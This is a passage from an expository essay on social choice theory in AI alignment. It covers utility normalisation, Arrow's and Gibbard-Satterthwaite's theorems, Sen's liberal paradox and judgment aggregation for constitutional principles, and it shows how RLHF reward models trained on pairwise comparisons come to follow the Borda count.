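On the 0-to-1 scale, adding an option that nobody wants can also change which policy wins. Suppose the company adds a policy E, under which the assistant campaigns for a political party. Groups 1 and 3 rate it 0 and Group 2 rates it −6. Group 2's range is now twice as wide, so its rescaled utilities for A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0.75. The totals become 0.625 for A, 0.51 for B and about 0.55 for C, so A wins instead of B.

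People can also exploit the scale by misreporting their preferences. With the original three policies, B wins with 0.51. If Group 3 falsely claims to dislike refusal as much as it dislikes the assistant's opinions, B falls to 0.35 and C, Group 3's favourite, wins with 0.465. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on the same research, every Pareto-efficient way of setting the scale has both problems unless it makes one person a dictator.

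MacAskill and his co-authors would set each person's scale once, using all the choices that might ever arise, instead of resetting it for each set of options. Policy E would then have affected the scale even before anyone proposed it. This also lets some choices matter more to one person than to another, as they surely do. But the company would have to know how people feel about a vast range of options and how likely each is to arise.

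### The person who cares about one outcome

Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, imagines a powerful AI system that learns everyone's utilities perfectly, equalises their variance and maximises the sum. One person, Bob, gives the highest possible utility to one outcome and the lowest to every other. Cederborg argues that Bob would get his outcome even if billions of people considered it the worst possible outcome.

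Suppose there are a million equally weighted outcomes, and Bob's utility is 1 for his favourite and 0 for the rest. Almost all his utilities are the same, so their variance is only about one millionth. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or about 0.001. To raise it to 1, the system has to multiply Bob's utilities by 1,000, which makes his favourite worth 1,000 points more than any other outcome.

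If someone's utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their standard deviation is 1/√12, or about 0.289. The system multiplies their utilities by about 3.46, so their best and worst outcomes are only 3.46 points apart. Since 1,000 / 3.46 is about 289, Bob outweighs about 289 such people even if his favourite is their worst outcome and the alternative is their best.

Bob's advantage grows with the square root of the number of outcomes. To outweigh eight billion people he needs about 8 × 10²⁰ outcomes, which is a small number compared with all the ways the world could be arranged. The problem disappears when there are few outcomes. With three, Bob has 2.12 points at stake, while a person with evenly spaced utilities has 2.45. This may be why the method looks safe in small examples.

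MacAskill and his co-authors also consider equalising the average gap between two randomly chosen outcomes. By the same arithmetic, Bob would then have even more influence, outweighing about 167,000 people. The 0-to-1 scale limits him to the influence of one person, but it has the faults described above.

A defender of equal variance could say that the outcomes should not all have equal weight. If Bob's favourite is likely to come up as an option, it should count for more in setting his scale, which would shrink his advantage. This is a fair reply, but Bob's favourite may be as unlikely as Cederborg supposes. A developer could also cap any one person's influence. A limit like this seems necessary in an open-ended system, and because equalising variance doesn't provide one, it has to come from a judgment about fairness.

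### Fair chances and separate people

Some critics would reject adding utilities even with a perfect common scale. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond considered two people with equal claims to a single benefit, and compared giving it to one of them with tossing a coin to decide who gets it. If the two outcomes are equally good, the expected-utility axioms imply that the toss is no better than simply picking someone. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a chance.

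The company faces a version of this problem when each group has equal weight. Adopting policy A gives the groups utilities of 10, 0 and 0, while drawing one of the three policies at random gives them 4, 3 and 3 on average. Both total 10, so adding utilities ranks them equally. Groups 2 and 3 could fairly complain that A gives them no chance of any benefit.

Someone who defends adding utilities can treat fairness as part of the options. "Policy A after a fair draw" and "policy A by decree" then count as different options, and people may well prefer the first. Their utilities would be higher for the draw, and the company could keep adding them up. But if we may redescribe the options whenever the axioms lead to an awkward result, the axioms no longer rule out much.

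Another problem arises after the draw. Suppose the draw picks A. The company can now adopt A or draw again, and if a draw is better than adopting A, it should draw again, and so on forever. Diamond's supporters would say that the groups have already had their fair chance. This is sensible, but it makes the value of adopting A depend on what happened before, so they too have to describe the options in more detail.

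John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), objected more broadly that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. You can reasonably put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because you are the one who benefits. But when the company chooses A because Group 1 gains so much, Group 2 gets none of that gain.

Harsanyi could answer that his theorem does not treat society as a single person with its own interests. The Pareto condition depends only on what is good for individuals. But the theorem also assumes that the aggregate ranking satisfies the expected-utility axioms, which requires society to rank lotteries as one rational person would. Someone persuaded by Rawls has good reason to question that assumption.

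Rawls's principle favours the worst-off, though he applied it to a society's basic institutions and to goods such as income, not to satisfied preferences. If the company follows it here, it picks C from the three policies, because C gives every group at least 2. To avoid choosing D over a lottery that everyone prefers, the company can score each lottery by the lowest average utility that any group gets from it. The lottery between A and B then scores 2 and D scores 1, so the company chooses the lottery. But A and B each score 0 on their own, and expected utility theory does not allow a mixture to be better than everything in it. A follower of Rawls can therefore respect everyone's preferences over lotteries, but must give up an axiom that many people find compelling for individuals.

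### Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism

Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it proved utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, whereas the theorem adds up numbers that represent preferences over lotteries, and those numbers may not measure well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a case in which a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Suppose one option gives two people 5 units of well-being each, and another gives one of them 10 units and the other nothing. A utilitarian is indifferent, since both options total 10 units of well-being. But the utilities add up to about 4.47 for the equal option and 3.16 for the unequal one. In this case, adding utilities gives priority to people who are badly off, as prioritarianism does. This answers part of Rawls's complaint, because a sum of utilities can favour equality in well-being.

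The square root describes a risk-averse person, who would rather have 5 units for certain than toss a coin for 10 or nothing. So Sen's point matters even to a developer with no interest in defending utilitarianism. Suppose C does exactly half as much good as B for the members of Group 2, but they dislike gambling, so their utility for C is 4 instead of 3. On the 0-to-1 scale, C's total rises from 0.465 to about 0.523, and C beats B. The company would be changing its policy because of how Group 2 feels about lotteries, even though neither policy involves one.

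Harsanyi's defenders have tried in several ways to show that utility measures well-being. One is to assume that a person is always better off with whichever lottery has more well-being on average. But this implies that a coin toss between doubling your well-being and losing it all is as good for you as keeping what you have, which few people would accept. John Broome suggests using the utilities derived from lotteries to define amounts of well-being, since it may not be clear what "twice as well off" means otherwise, but the theorem then supports utilitarianism partly by stipulation.

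In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) follow a hint from Sen and start from a utilitarian ranking of options that involve no risk. They prove that anyone who obeys the theorem's conditions must then evaluate social states by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. This gives the theorem more ethical content than Sen allowed, but only for someone who already accepts that adding up well-being makes sense. The weights may also be unequal.

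Despite the dispute, an AI system that aims at preferences can use the sum as a consistent way to trade people's preferences off against each other. But because of the dispute, we can't simply conclude from a high total that people are doing well.

### People who believe different things

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone agrees about the probabilities, and fails when people use their own subjective ones. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Philippe Mongin (1995) proved that when people differ in both beliefs and values, there is in general no acceptable way to build one set of probabilities and one set of utilities that respects every unanimous preference. The usual way around this is to make one person a dictator.

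The reason is that people with different beliefs can agree on a bet. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob believes the reverse.

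If the robot halves the cake, both get 20. Suppose it gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer the bet. But no robot that keeps fixed weights on their utilities can carry it out. If Alice's weight is below a third, the robot gives Bob everything, and if it is above two thirds, it gives Alice everything. In between, it halves the cake whatever the colour. (At exactly a third or two thirds, it is indifferent between two of these options, but never between giving Alice everything and giving Bob everything.) Critch shows that any such robot leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27.

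His solution is to let the weights change. The robot uses each person's own beliefs to estimate what that person would gain, and whenever it observes something, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability they had given to that observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Alice now has nine tenths of the total weight, which is enough for her to get the whole cake. Critch proves that every Pareto-efficient policy for people with different beliefs must behave like this. When people share beliefs, their relative weights stay the same and the robot uses Harsanyi's sum.

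The rule could change the assistant's policy quite suddenly. Suppose the company tries A for a year, starting with weights equal to the groups' shares of the population, and complaints about bias rise sharply. Group 1 had thought this 20% likely, while Groups 2 and 3 had thought it 60% likely. The groups' new weights are about 0.21, 0.50 and 0.29. With the original utilities, the totals are now 2.14 for A, 4.14 for B and 3.36 for C, so the company switches to B. Group 1 still wants the assistant's opinions as much as before, but it has lost influence because it predicted badly.

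This result is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks people should have an equal say regardless of what they know. People with little education or access to information may predict worse through no fault of their own, and the rule would gradually take away their influence. Critch answers that everyone expected to gain from the arrangement when they agreed to it. That is a good answer for two parties who negotiate as equals, such as the nations he has in mind, but a weaker one for a company's users, who never agreed to bet their influence on their predictions.

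Critch's result also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen the robot's camera being tested, Alice should want to learn what he saw before betting against him. Critch lists other problems, including that people may misreport their beliefs to gain influence. Pareto efficiency also does not determine the starting weights, since a robot that cares only about Alice is Pareto efficient too. Critch expects the parties to settle those weights by bargaining, taking into account what each could get without a deal.

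## Combining rankings by vote: what the impossibility theorems rule out

Adding utilities requires a common scale, and every way of choosing one is open to dispute. The company could avoid that dispute by asking people only to rank the policies, as voters do in many elections. Rankings don't record how strongly anyone feels, so combining them doesn't require a common scale.

In the running example, Group 1 (45%) ranks the policies A, C, B; Group 2 (35%) ranks them B, C, A; and Group 3 (20%) ranks them C, B, A. Plurality, the simplest voting rule, counts first choices and picks A, the policy under which the assistant gives its own opinion. But in pairwise votes, C beats A by 55 to 45 and beats B by 65 to 35. B also beats A by 55 to 45, so the plurality winner loses to both rivals.

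A third familiar rule, instant runoff, eliminates the policy with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Here it eliminates C, Group 3's votes go to B, and B wins by 55 to 45. So with the same rankings, the winner can be A, B or C, depending on the rule.

Many people think an option that beats every other in pairwise votes, as C does, should win, but sometimes no such option exists.

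### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose that the three groups are equal in size and that their rankings are different:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Different two-thirds majorities prefer A to B (Groups 1 and 3), B to C (Groups 1 and 2), and C to A (Groups 2 and 3). This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

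Whichever policy the company adopts, two thirds of the people would prefer a particular alternative. Holding the votes one after another doesn't help, because whoever sets the order can choose the winner. If people vote on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B against C, A wins, and if they start with A against C, B wins.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule for combining rankings could do better. He started from conditions that a good rule should meet, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their now standard form:

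1. The rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have (unrestricted domain).
2. The result is a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle (social ordering).
3. If everyone prefers X to Y, the rule ranks X above Y (weak Pareto).
4. There is no single person whose preferences the rule follows whatever everybody else wants (non-dictatorship).
5. The rule's ranking of X against Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y, and not on what anyone thinks of a third option (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

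Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

The cycle shows why they clash. Suppose Groups 1 and 2 always get their way when they agree. Both prefer B to C, so the rule must rank B above C. If it also ranks A above C, Group 1 gets its way against everyone else, because the other groups prefer C to A. If it doesn't, A is no higher than C and therefore below B. Group 2 then gets its way against everyone else, because it alone prefers B to A.

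So one group has prevailed alone on one pair of policies. By independence, it will prevail on that pair whenever everyone else opposes it, however anyone ranks the remaining policy. Its power also extends to other pairs. Suppose Group 1 can always put A above C, and that it ranks the policies A, C, B while everyone else ranks them C, B, A. The rule puts A above C because Group 1 does, and C above B because everyone does. It must then put A above B, although everyone outside Group 1 prefers B to A. Similar steps give Group 1 power over the remaining pairs.

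We can split Group 1 in two, repeat the argument, and keep splitting whichever part prevails until one person has all the power. The argument can start with the whole population because the Pareto condition guarantees that everyone gets their way when they all agree. So any rule that meets the other four conditions has a dictator.

Mishra (2023) points out in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that a rule giving all the power to two people would formally satisfy the non-dictatorship condition, but that we would still call it undemocratic.

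### Rules that conflict and preferences that conflict

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet certain conditions all at once. This doesn't mean that people's preferences cannot be jointly satisfied, and either problem can occur without the other.

If everyone ranks C first, the company can give every person their favourite policy, but the theorem still applies to its rule because the rule must also handle all the other rankings people might have had. If there are only two policies and people disagree about which is better, somebody will be disappointed whatever the company does, but majority rule meets all five conditions because two options can't form a cycle. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when the company can satisfy everyone, because all three groups might find every policy acceptable despite ranking them differently.

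Mishra applies the theorem to training from human feedback and concludes that there is no unique voting rule for aligning AI systems while respecting democratic norms, by which he means treating every rater equally. But the theorem isn't about uniqueness. Plurality and instant runoff both treat every rater equally, and each fails one of Arrow's other conditions. The theorem does imply that a developer has to choose which condition to give up, and that developers who choose differently can build different systems from the same ratings.

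Mishra illustrates this with a cycle in which the options have 45%, 30% and 25% of first choices. He misidentifies the plurality winner, which is the option with 45%, but his point still holds because an instant runoff picks the option with 30%. He rightly recommends that developers publish their voting rules, since outsiders could not otherwise tell whether two systems differ because of their raters or their rules.

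The theorem also does not show how often a rule will fail. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that classical guarantees typically concern the worst case and ignore which preferences are common in real data. If raters' rankings almost never form cycles, a developer might reasonably use pairwise majority voting and have a plan for the exceptions. Bachmann and colleagues want to judge AI systems by social-choice conditions, and doing so can still be informative when no system can meet all of them.

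### Ways out and what they cost

The company may not need a rule that works for every possible set of rankings. In 1948 Duncan Black studied cases in which the options lie along a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Black proved that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, pairwise majority voting never produces a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites.

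The groups in the running example have preferences of this kind. We can order the policies by how much of the assistant's own view a user hears, from its opinion (A) through the main positions (C) to refusal (B). In that order, the policies are the first choice of 45%, 20% and 35% of voters, so the median voter is in Group 3 and C wins. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that the preferences in a Condorcet cycle are not of this kind, however the options are ordered. Preferences of this kind never rank the middle of three policies last, but in the cycle each policy is some group's last choice.

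This works only if people's preferences are single-peaked. If users also care about the tone, length or sources of an assistant's answers, there may be no single line on which to place its policies. Some other restrictions on preferences don't prevent cycles. Suppose three selfish people vote on how to divide $10, and the first plan gives them $6, $4 and $0, the second $0, $6 and $4, and the third $4, $0 and $6. Everyone just wants more money, but majorities prefer the second plan to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence that deliberation brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, so a developer might get fewer cycles by letting people discuss the policies before they vote.

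**Using strengths or grades.** Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets Arrow's theorem aside, arguing that it depends on constraints that may not apply to AI systems, namely that different people's preferences are incomparable and that the rule must give people an incentive to be honest. He is right that comparable preferences would provide an escape. But Sen showed that knowing how strong each person's preferences are does not help unless we can compare those strengths between people, so we would still have to find a common scale. Arrow's conditions don't include an incentive to be honest, and the theorem about that came two decades later.

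Grades may offer a less demanding way around Arrow's theorem. Each person grades each policy as excellent, good, poor and so on, and the company ranks the policies by their median grade. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a more refined version of this method. Median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. If we treat the utilities in the original table as marks out of ten, the medians are 0 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so B wins, whereas A won when we added the same numbers over the whole population.

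But the grades must mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If one person's "good" may be another's "terrible", grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and an impossibility theorem similar to Arrow's applies.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) conclude from the research that followed Arrow that a developer who has only rankings must give up independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes. That means letting the comparison of two options depend partly on how people rank other options.

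The Borda count does this by giving an option points for its position in each ranking. Suppose the company adds a policy F, under which the assistant gives its own opinion in a hectoring tone. With four policies, a first choice earns 3 points, a second choice 2, a third choice 1 and a last choice 0. Groups 2 and 3 put F last. If Group 1 does too, C wins with 220 points per 100 people, and A and B get 190 each. But if Group 1 puts F second, just below A, C falls to 175 and A wins with 190, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and C and nobody thinks F is the best policy.

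A defender can reply that a third option is often relevant. Gerry Mackie gives the example of the 2000 United States presidential election. Whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush should not depend on what people thought of Abraham Lincoln, but Ralph Nader was on the ballot, so it may be reasonable to consider what people thought of him. If a voter ranks several options between Gore and Bush, that is some evidence that the voter strongly prefers one to the other.

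It is poor evidence, though, when the list of options is arbitrary. Conitzer and colleagues warn that a chatbot can easily produce several nearly identical responses, and that these can badly distort a Borda count, which some standard training methods implicitly use. Giving up independence also leaves the developer with many rules to choose from. They give an example with 23 voters in which the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs (which here breaks a cycle of majority preferences by ignoring the narrowest majority) each put a different option first.

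Allan Gibbard relaxed Arrow's demand for a full ranking by studying rules whose strict preferences must be transitive but whose ties need not be. Any such rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives power to an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way when they all agree and can each prevent the rule from ranking an option above one they prefer. Making everybody a member is fair, but it leaves A, B and C tied whenever each is somebody's favourite.

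Eckersley would let an AI system leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. His argument comes from population ethics, the study of how to rank populations that differ in size and well-being. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy several plausible principles at once, because together they produce a cycle. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. He adds that learning the function from people would not help, since their pairwise choices would reflect the same conflict.

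He also proves that leaving just one comparison open never repairs such a cycle. In the Condorcet cycle, for example, a system that accepts that A is above B and B is above C must also rank A above C, so it can't leave the third comparison open. It has to suspend judgment on at least two of the three pairs.

The proof is sound, but a system with an incomplete ranking still has to act. Eckersley suggests it might do nothing, ask a human or choose at random, and admits that none of these is ideal. If the assistant does nothing when someone asks a political question, it has in effect adopted policy B, one of the policies in dispute. One could instead give up one of Arrhenius's principles. Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree about which to give up, but that is a judgment about politics and risk, which the theorem doesn't settle.

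**Choosing by lottery.** In the cycle, choosing each policy with equal probability treats the three groups alike. More elaborate rules, such as maximal lotteries, derive the probabilities from the sizes of the majorities. Conitzer and colleagues observe that language models already vary their responses at random. They suggest that on a controversial question this may be fairer than always giving the same answer, which will inevitably leave out something relevant.

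However, people who ask the same question will then get different treatment, and whatever policy the lottery picks, two thirds of the people will still prefer a particular alternative. A simple lottery can also give a good compromise little chance of being chosen. In the running example, if the company adopts the favourite policy of a randomly chosen person, C has only a 20% chance, although it beats both rivals.

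### Raters who misreport

So far the people in the example have ranked the policies honestly, but under plurality Group 3 has a reason not to. Its favourite, C, has only 20% of first choices, and if everyone votes honestly, the winner is A, the policy Group 3 likes least. If its members vote for B instead, B wins with 55%.

Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that this problem is general. If a rule picks one winner from people's rankings, works for every possible set of rankings, and allows at least three options to win, then either it has a dictator or someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

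In AI training, the voters are often raters who score a model's responses. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two other raters to give it 6 each. If the developer averages the scores, the rater gets a result of 5 by reporting honestly and 4 by reporting 0, which is closer to what the rater wants. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so the rater gains nothing by lying. The median doesn't contradict the theorem, because preferences about a single score are single-peaked, meaning that the rater likes the result less the further it is from 3.

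The median loses this advantage if a rater cares about which of two responses gets the higher score. Suppose three raters honestly score the two responses 7 and 6, 4 and 5, and 2 and 3. The medians are 4 and 5, so the second response wins. If the first rater gives the second response 0 instead of 6, its median falls to 3 and the first response, which that rater prefers, wins. Since training pushes a model towards whichever responses score higher, a rater who wants to influence the model has reason to care about which response wins.

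Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider misreporting less pressing in AI training than in elections, because there are so many possible responses and the outcome is a function for scoring them rather than a single winner. They cite a result on a simpler task, sorting items into two categories, in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change a model's output substantially. This suggests that a lone rater would have little effect, and contractors paid by the hour may not care enough to lie. Manipulation is a greater concern for an assistant that learns from its users how to discuss politics, because a party or campaign group might well be able to organise a tenth of them.

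A system that infers preferences from behaviour has the same weakness. In Russell's paperclip problem, the person gave up two cents to influence what the robot would infer. That signal was honest because only one person's preferences mattered. If two people were competing for the robot's help, either might gain by misleading it.

### Two readers and one book

In 1970 Sen found a different conflict, between respecting unanimous preferences and letting people control their own lives. His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to read it.

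| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person has the final say over whether he reads the book himself. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so Prude reading it ranks above Lewd reading it. Each of the three outcomes therefore ranks below another, and none can be chosen as best.

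Sen proved that no rule can guarantee both the Pareto condition and this minimal control for at least two people, whatever their preferences. The proof doesn't use independence, so switching to a rule like the Borda count won't avoid the conflict. The conflict arises because each man cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. The company could ignore such preferences, but then it would also ignore a parent's concern for a child. Or it could treat rights as constraints that come before any counting of preferences.

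Mishra adapts the example to two raters and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that its agenda is too complicated for either label. One rater ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra argues that respecting the raters' rights puts "not fascist" above "complicated" and "complicated" above "fascist", and finds an inconsistency.

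But this ranking is consistent. The raters agree only that "complicated" is better than "fascist", and the ranking also places it higher. To reproduce Sen's conflict, the second rater would have to rank the statements "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated", in that order, which would be strange for someone who thinks the party is not fascist.

Mishra also concludes that any system trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. That claim is stronger than Sen's theorem supports, because the theorem shows only that rights and unanimity conflict under some possible preferences. If people care only about what their own assistants say to them, each person can decide that without any such conflict. Mishra's advice to build systems for particular groups of users may still be sensible, since each system would have fewer disagreements to settle.

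### Voting on principles

A company could have people vote on general principles instead of policies or responses. In constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, a model critiques and revises its answers according to a written list of principles. Conitzer and colleagues note that the method's inventors chose their original list in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes, and ask how to combine many people's views into a more representative list.

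Suppose three people vote on two principles. Principle p is that the assistant should answer every political question, and principle q is that it should never influence how anyone votes. They also vote on whether it should follow both.

| Voter | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

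Even when every voter is consistent, the majority can contradict itself by accepting p, accepting q and rejecting "p and q". The study of such cases, called judgment aggregation, grew out of work on courts, where judges may agree on a verdict for incompatible reasons, or disagree on it even though there is a majority on every relevant point.

A company that adopts principles one at a time would include both p and q, and might never notice that two thirds of the voters reject the combination. It could avoid the contradiction by treating p and q as premises and deducing the rest, but then somebody has to decide which statements are premises. If the premises were instead p and "p and q", the company would deduce from the same voters' views that the assistant should not follow q. Requiring more than two thirds of the votes also prevents contradictions here, but then neither principle would pass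 and the assistant would have no guidance. The company could also have people rank complete lists of principles, but Arrow's theorem would then apply to the lists.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest another arrangement, in which the principles are treated as voters and each one ranks the assistant's possible responses. This can also lead to cycles. If three responses are ranked A, B, C by honesty, B, C, A by helpfulness and C, A, B by harmlessness, then a majority of the principles favors A over B, B over C and C over A, the same cycle as with the three equal groups.

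The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when the rankings come from moral criteria instead of voters. A person's ranking of the same options might change, but a criterion allows only one, so there is no reason to require a rule that works for every possible set of rankings. This argument helps less with a chatbot than with a person making a single decision, because each new prompt brings new responses to rank under the principles, and the company needs a method that works for all of them.

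A better reply is that some of Arrow's conditions matter less for principles than for people. A rule that always ranked options by harmlessness, and used the other principles only to break ties, would be a dictatorship in Arrow's sense. This would not be unfair to the other principles, which have no claim to an equal say, but the people who care most about honesty or helpfulness might reasonably object.

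## What training on human comparisons actually aggregates

Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback rarely choose a voting rule deliberately. But under ideal conditions, the usual training method follows the Borda count, which the last section described.

### From comparisons to a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they like better. The developer uses these judgments to train a reward model, a function that scores a chatbot's responses. The developer then tunes the chatbot to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

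To fit the scores, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(X) and r(Y) are the scores of two responses, a rater picks X over Y with probability

σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If X leads by one point it is 73%, and if X leads by three points it is 95%. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded answers most likely, which means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

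log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser)))

Each term is small when the winner's score is far above the loser's and large when it is far below.

The formula works well for one person who knows what she likes but sometimes makes mistakes. Halpern and colleagues point out that when raters disagree, it treats them as interchangeable and treats their conflicting answers as noise around a shared truth.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

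Suppose the company's raters compare each pair of policies equally often and always pick the one they rank higher. The table shows the share of comparisons that each policy wins.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: own opinion | – | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| B: refusal | 0.55 | – | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| C: main positions | 0.55 | 0.65 | – | 1.20 |

The best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0 for B and about 0.41 for C. With these scores, the formula predicts that C wins 60% of its comparisons with A and with B, and that A and B each win half of theirs with each other. All three predictions are wrong, but each option's predicted shares add up to the correct total, which is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.20 for C and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.90 for both A and B.

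At the best fit, each response's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Raising a response's score slightly changes the loss in proportion to its predicted wins minus its actual wins. If that difference weren't zero, a small change to the score, up or down, would reduce the loss.

Let f(t) be the average share of comparisons that the formula predicts a response with score t will win against a randomly drawn response, counting a response as tied with itself. This share always rises with t. At the best fit, f(r(X)) equals the share that X actually wins, so a response that wins more must have a higher score. A response's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, so the reward model ranks responses by Borda score. According to Halpern and colleagues, the central equation already appeared in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician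 Ernst Zermelo.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to each response. Under those conditions, C wins, and A and B tie for last place.

The tuning step then exaggerates the difference. In theory, tuning multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(s × r), where s measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original model was equally likely to follow each policy, the tuned chatbot follows C 43% of the time with s = 1 and 97% of the time with s = 10, although 45% of people prefer A to C. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, leads to the same ordering.

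A response does well under Borda if many people find it better than most alternatives, even if nobody values it highly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries have a higher average value (1.33) than medium ones (1). But if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, medium summaries win just over half their comparisons with each of the others, so training favours them.

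The Borda score also depends on which alternatives the developer shows people. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, estimating how strongly different groups favoured each answer. With everyone's preferences held fixed, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top answer in 136. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the appearances from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. These results were calculated from survey data, not measured in trained chatbots, but they suggest that the problem can arise with ordinary preferences.

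Some developers first take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner. This changes the voting rule, although it looks like data cleaning. A majority of 51% now counts as much as one of 99%, and the reward model ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. In the running example, C wins two contests, B wins one and A wins none, so B now ranks above A instead of tying with it.

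### Near-copies

Conitzer and colleagues warned that nearly identical responses can distort a Borda count. Suppose that 60% of people prefer response X to response Y. With only these two, X wins. Then the chatbot also produces Y′, a copy of Y with a spelling mistake, and everyone ranks Y′ immediately below Y.

| Response | Against X | Against Y | Against Y′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
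| Y | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Y′ | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

Y now wins because it beats its misspelt copy by a wide margin. The Copeland rule would still choose X, because a majority prefers it to each of the others.

Developers can delete exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to catch. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and co-authors that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Responses in a crowded region therefore split that region's weight.

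This works when raters can barely tell the copies apart. In the running example, adding a paraphrase of C puts A ahead of B, because A does better than B against C. If C and its paraphrase share one policy's weight, A and B tie again.

It does not stop the misspelt copy from putting Y ahead of X, though. If X gets half the weight, and Y and Y′ a quarter each, then Y's weighted average is 0.575 and X's is 0.55. The guarantee requires people's choices to change only gradually as responses change, but here a single typo moves the vote from an even split to 100%. The developer also has to decide what makes two responses close, since two answers that differ only by the word "not" are spelled almost the same but have opposite meanings.

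### Losing a preference that everyone shares

A real reward model computes a response's score from features of the response. This lets it score responses that nobody has rated, but it also means the model can't choose the best-fitting score for each response separately. As a result, it can score one response below another even when everyone prefers the first, which can't happen with the Borda count.

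Imagine a reward model that sees only two features, humour and detail, and gives each a fixed weight. People compare four responses, with these invented measurements:

| Response | Humour | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 |
| Funny | 2 | 1 |
| Detailed | 1 | 11 |
| Edited | 0.9 | 1.1 |

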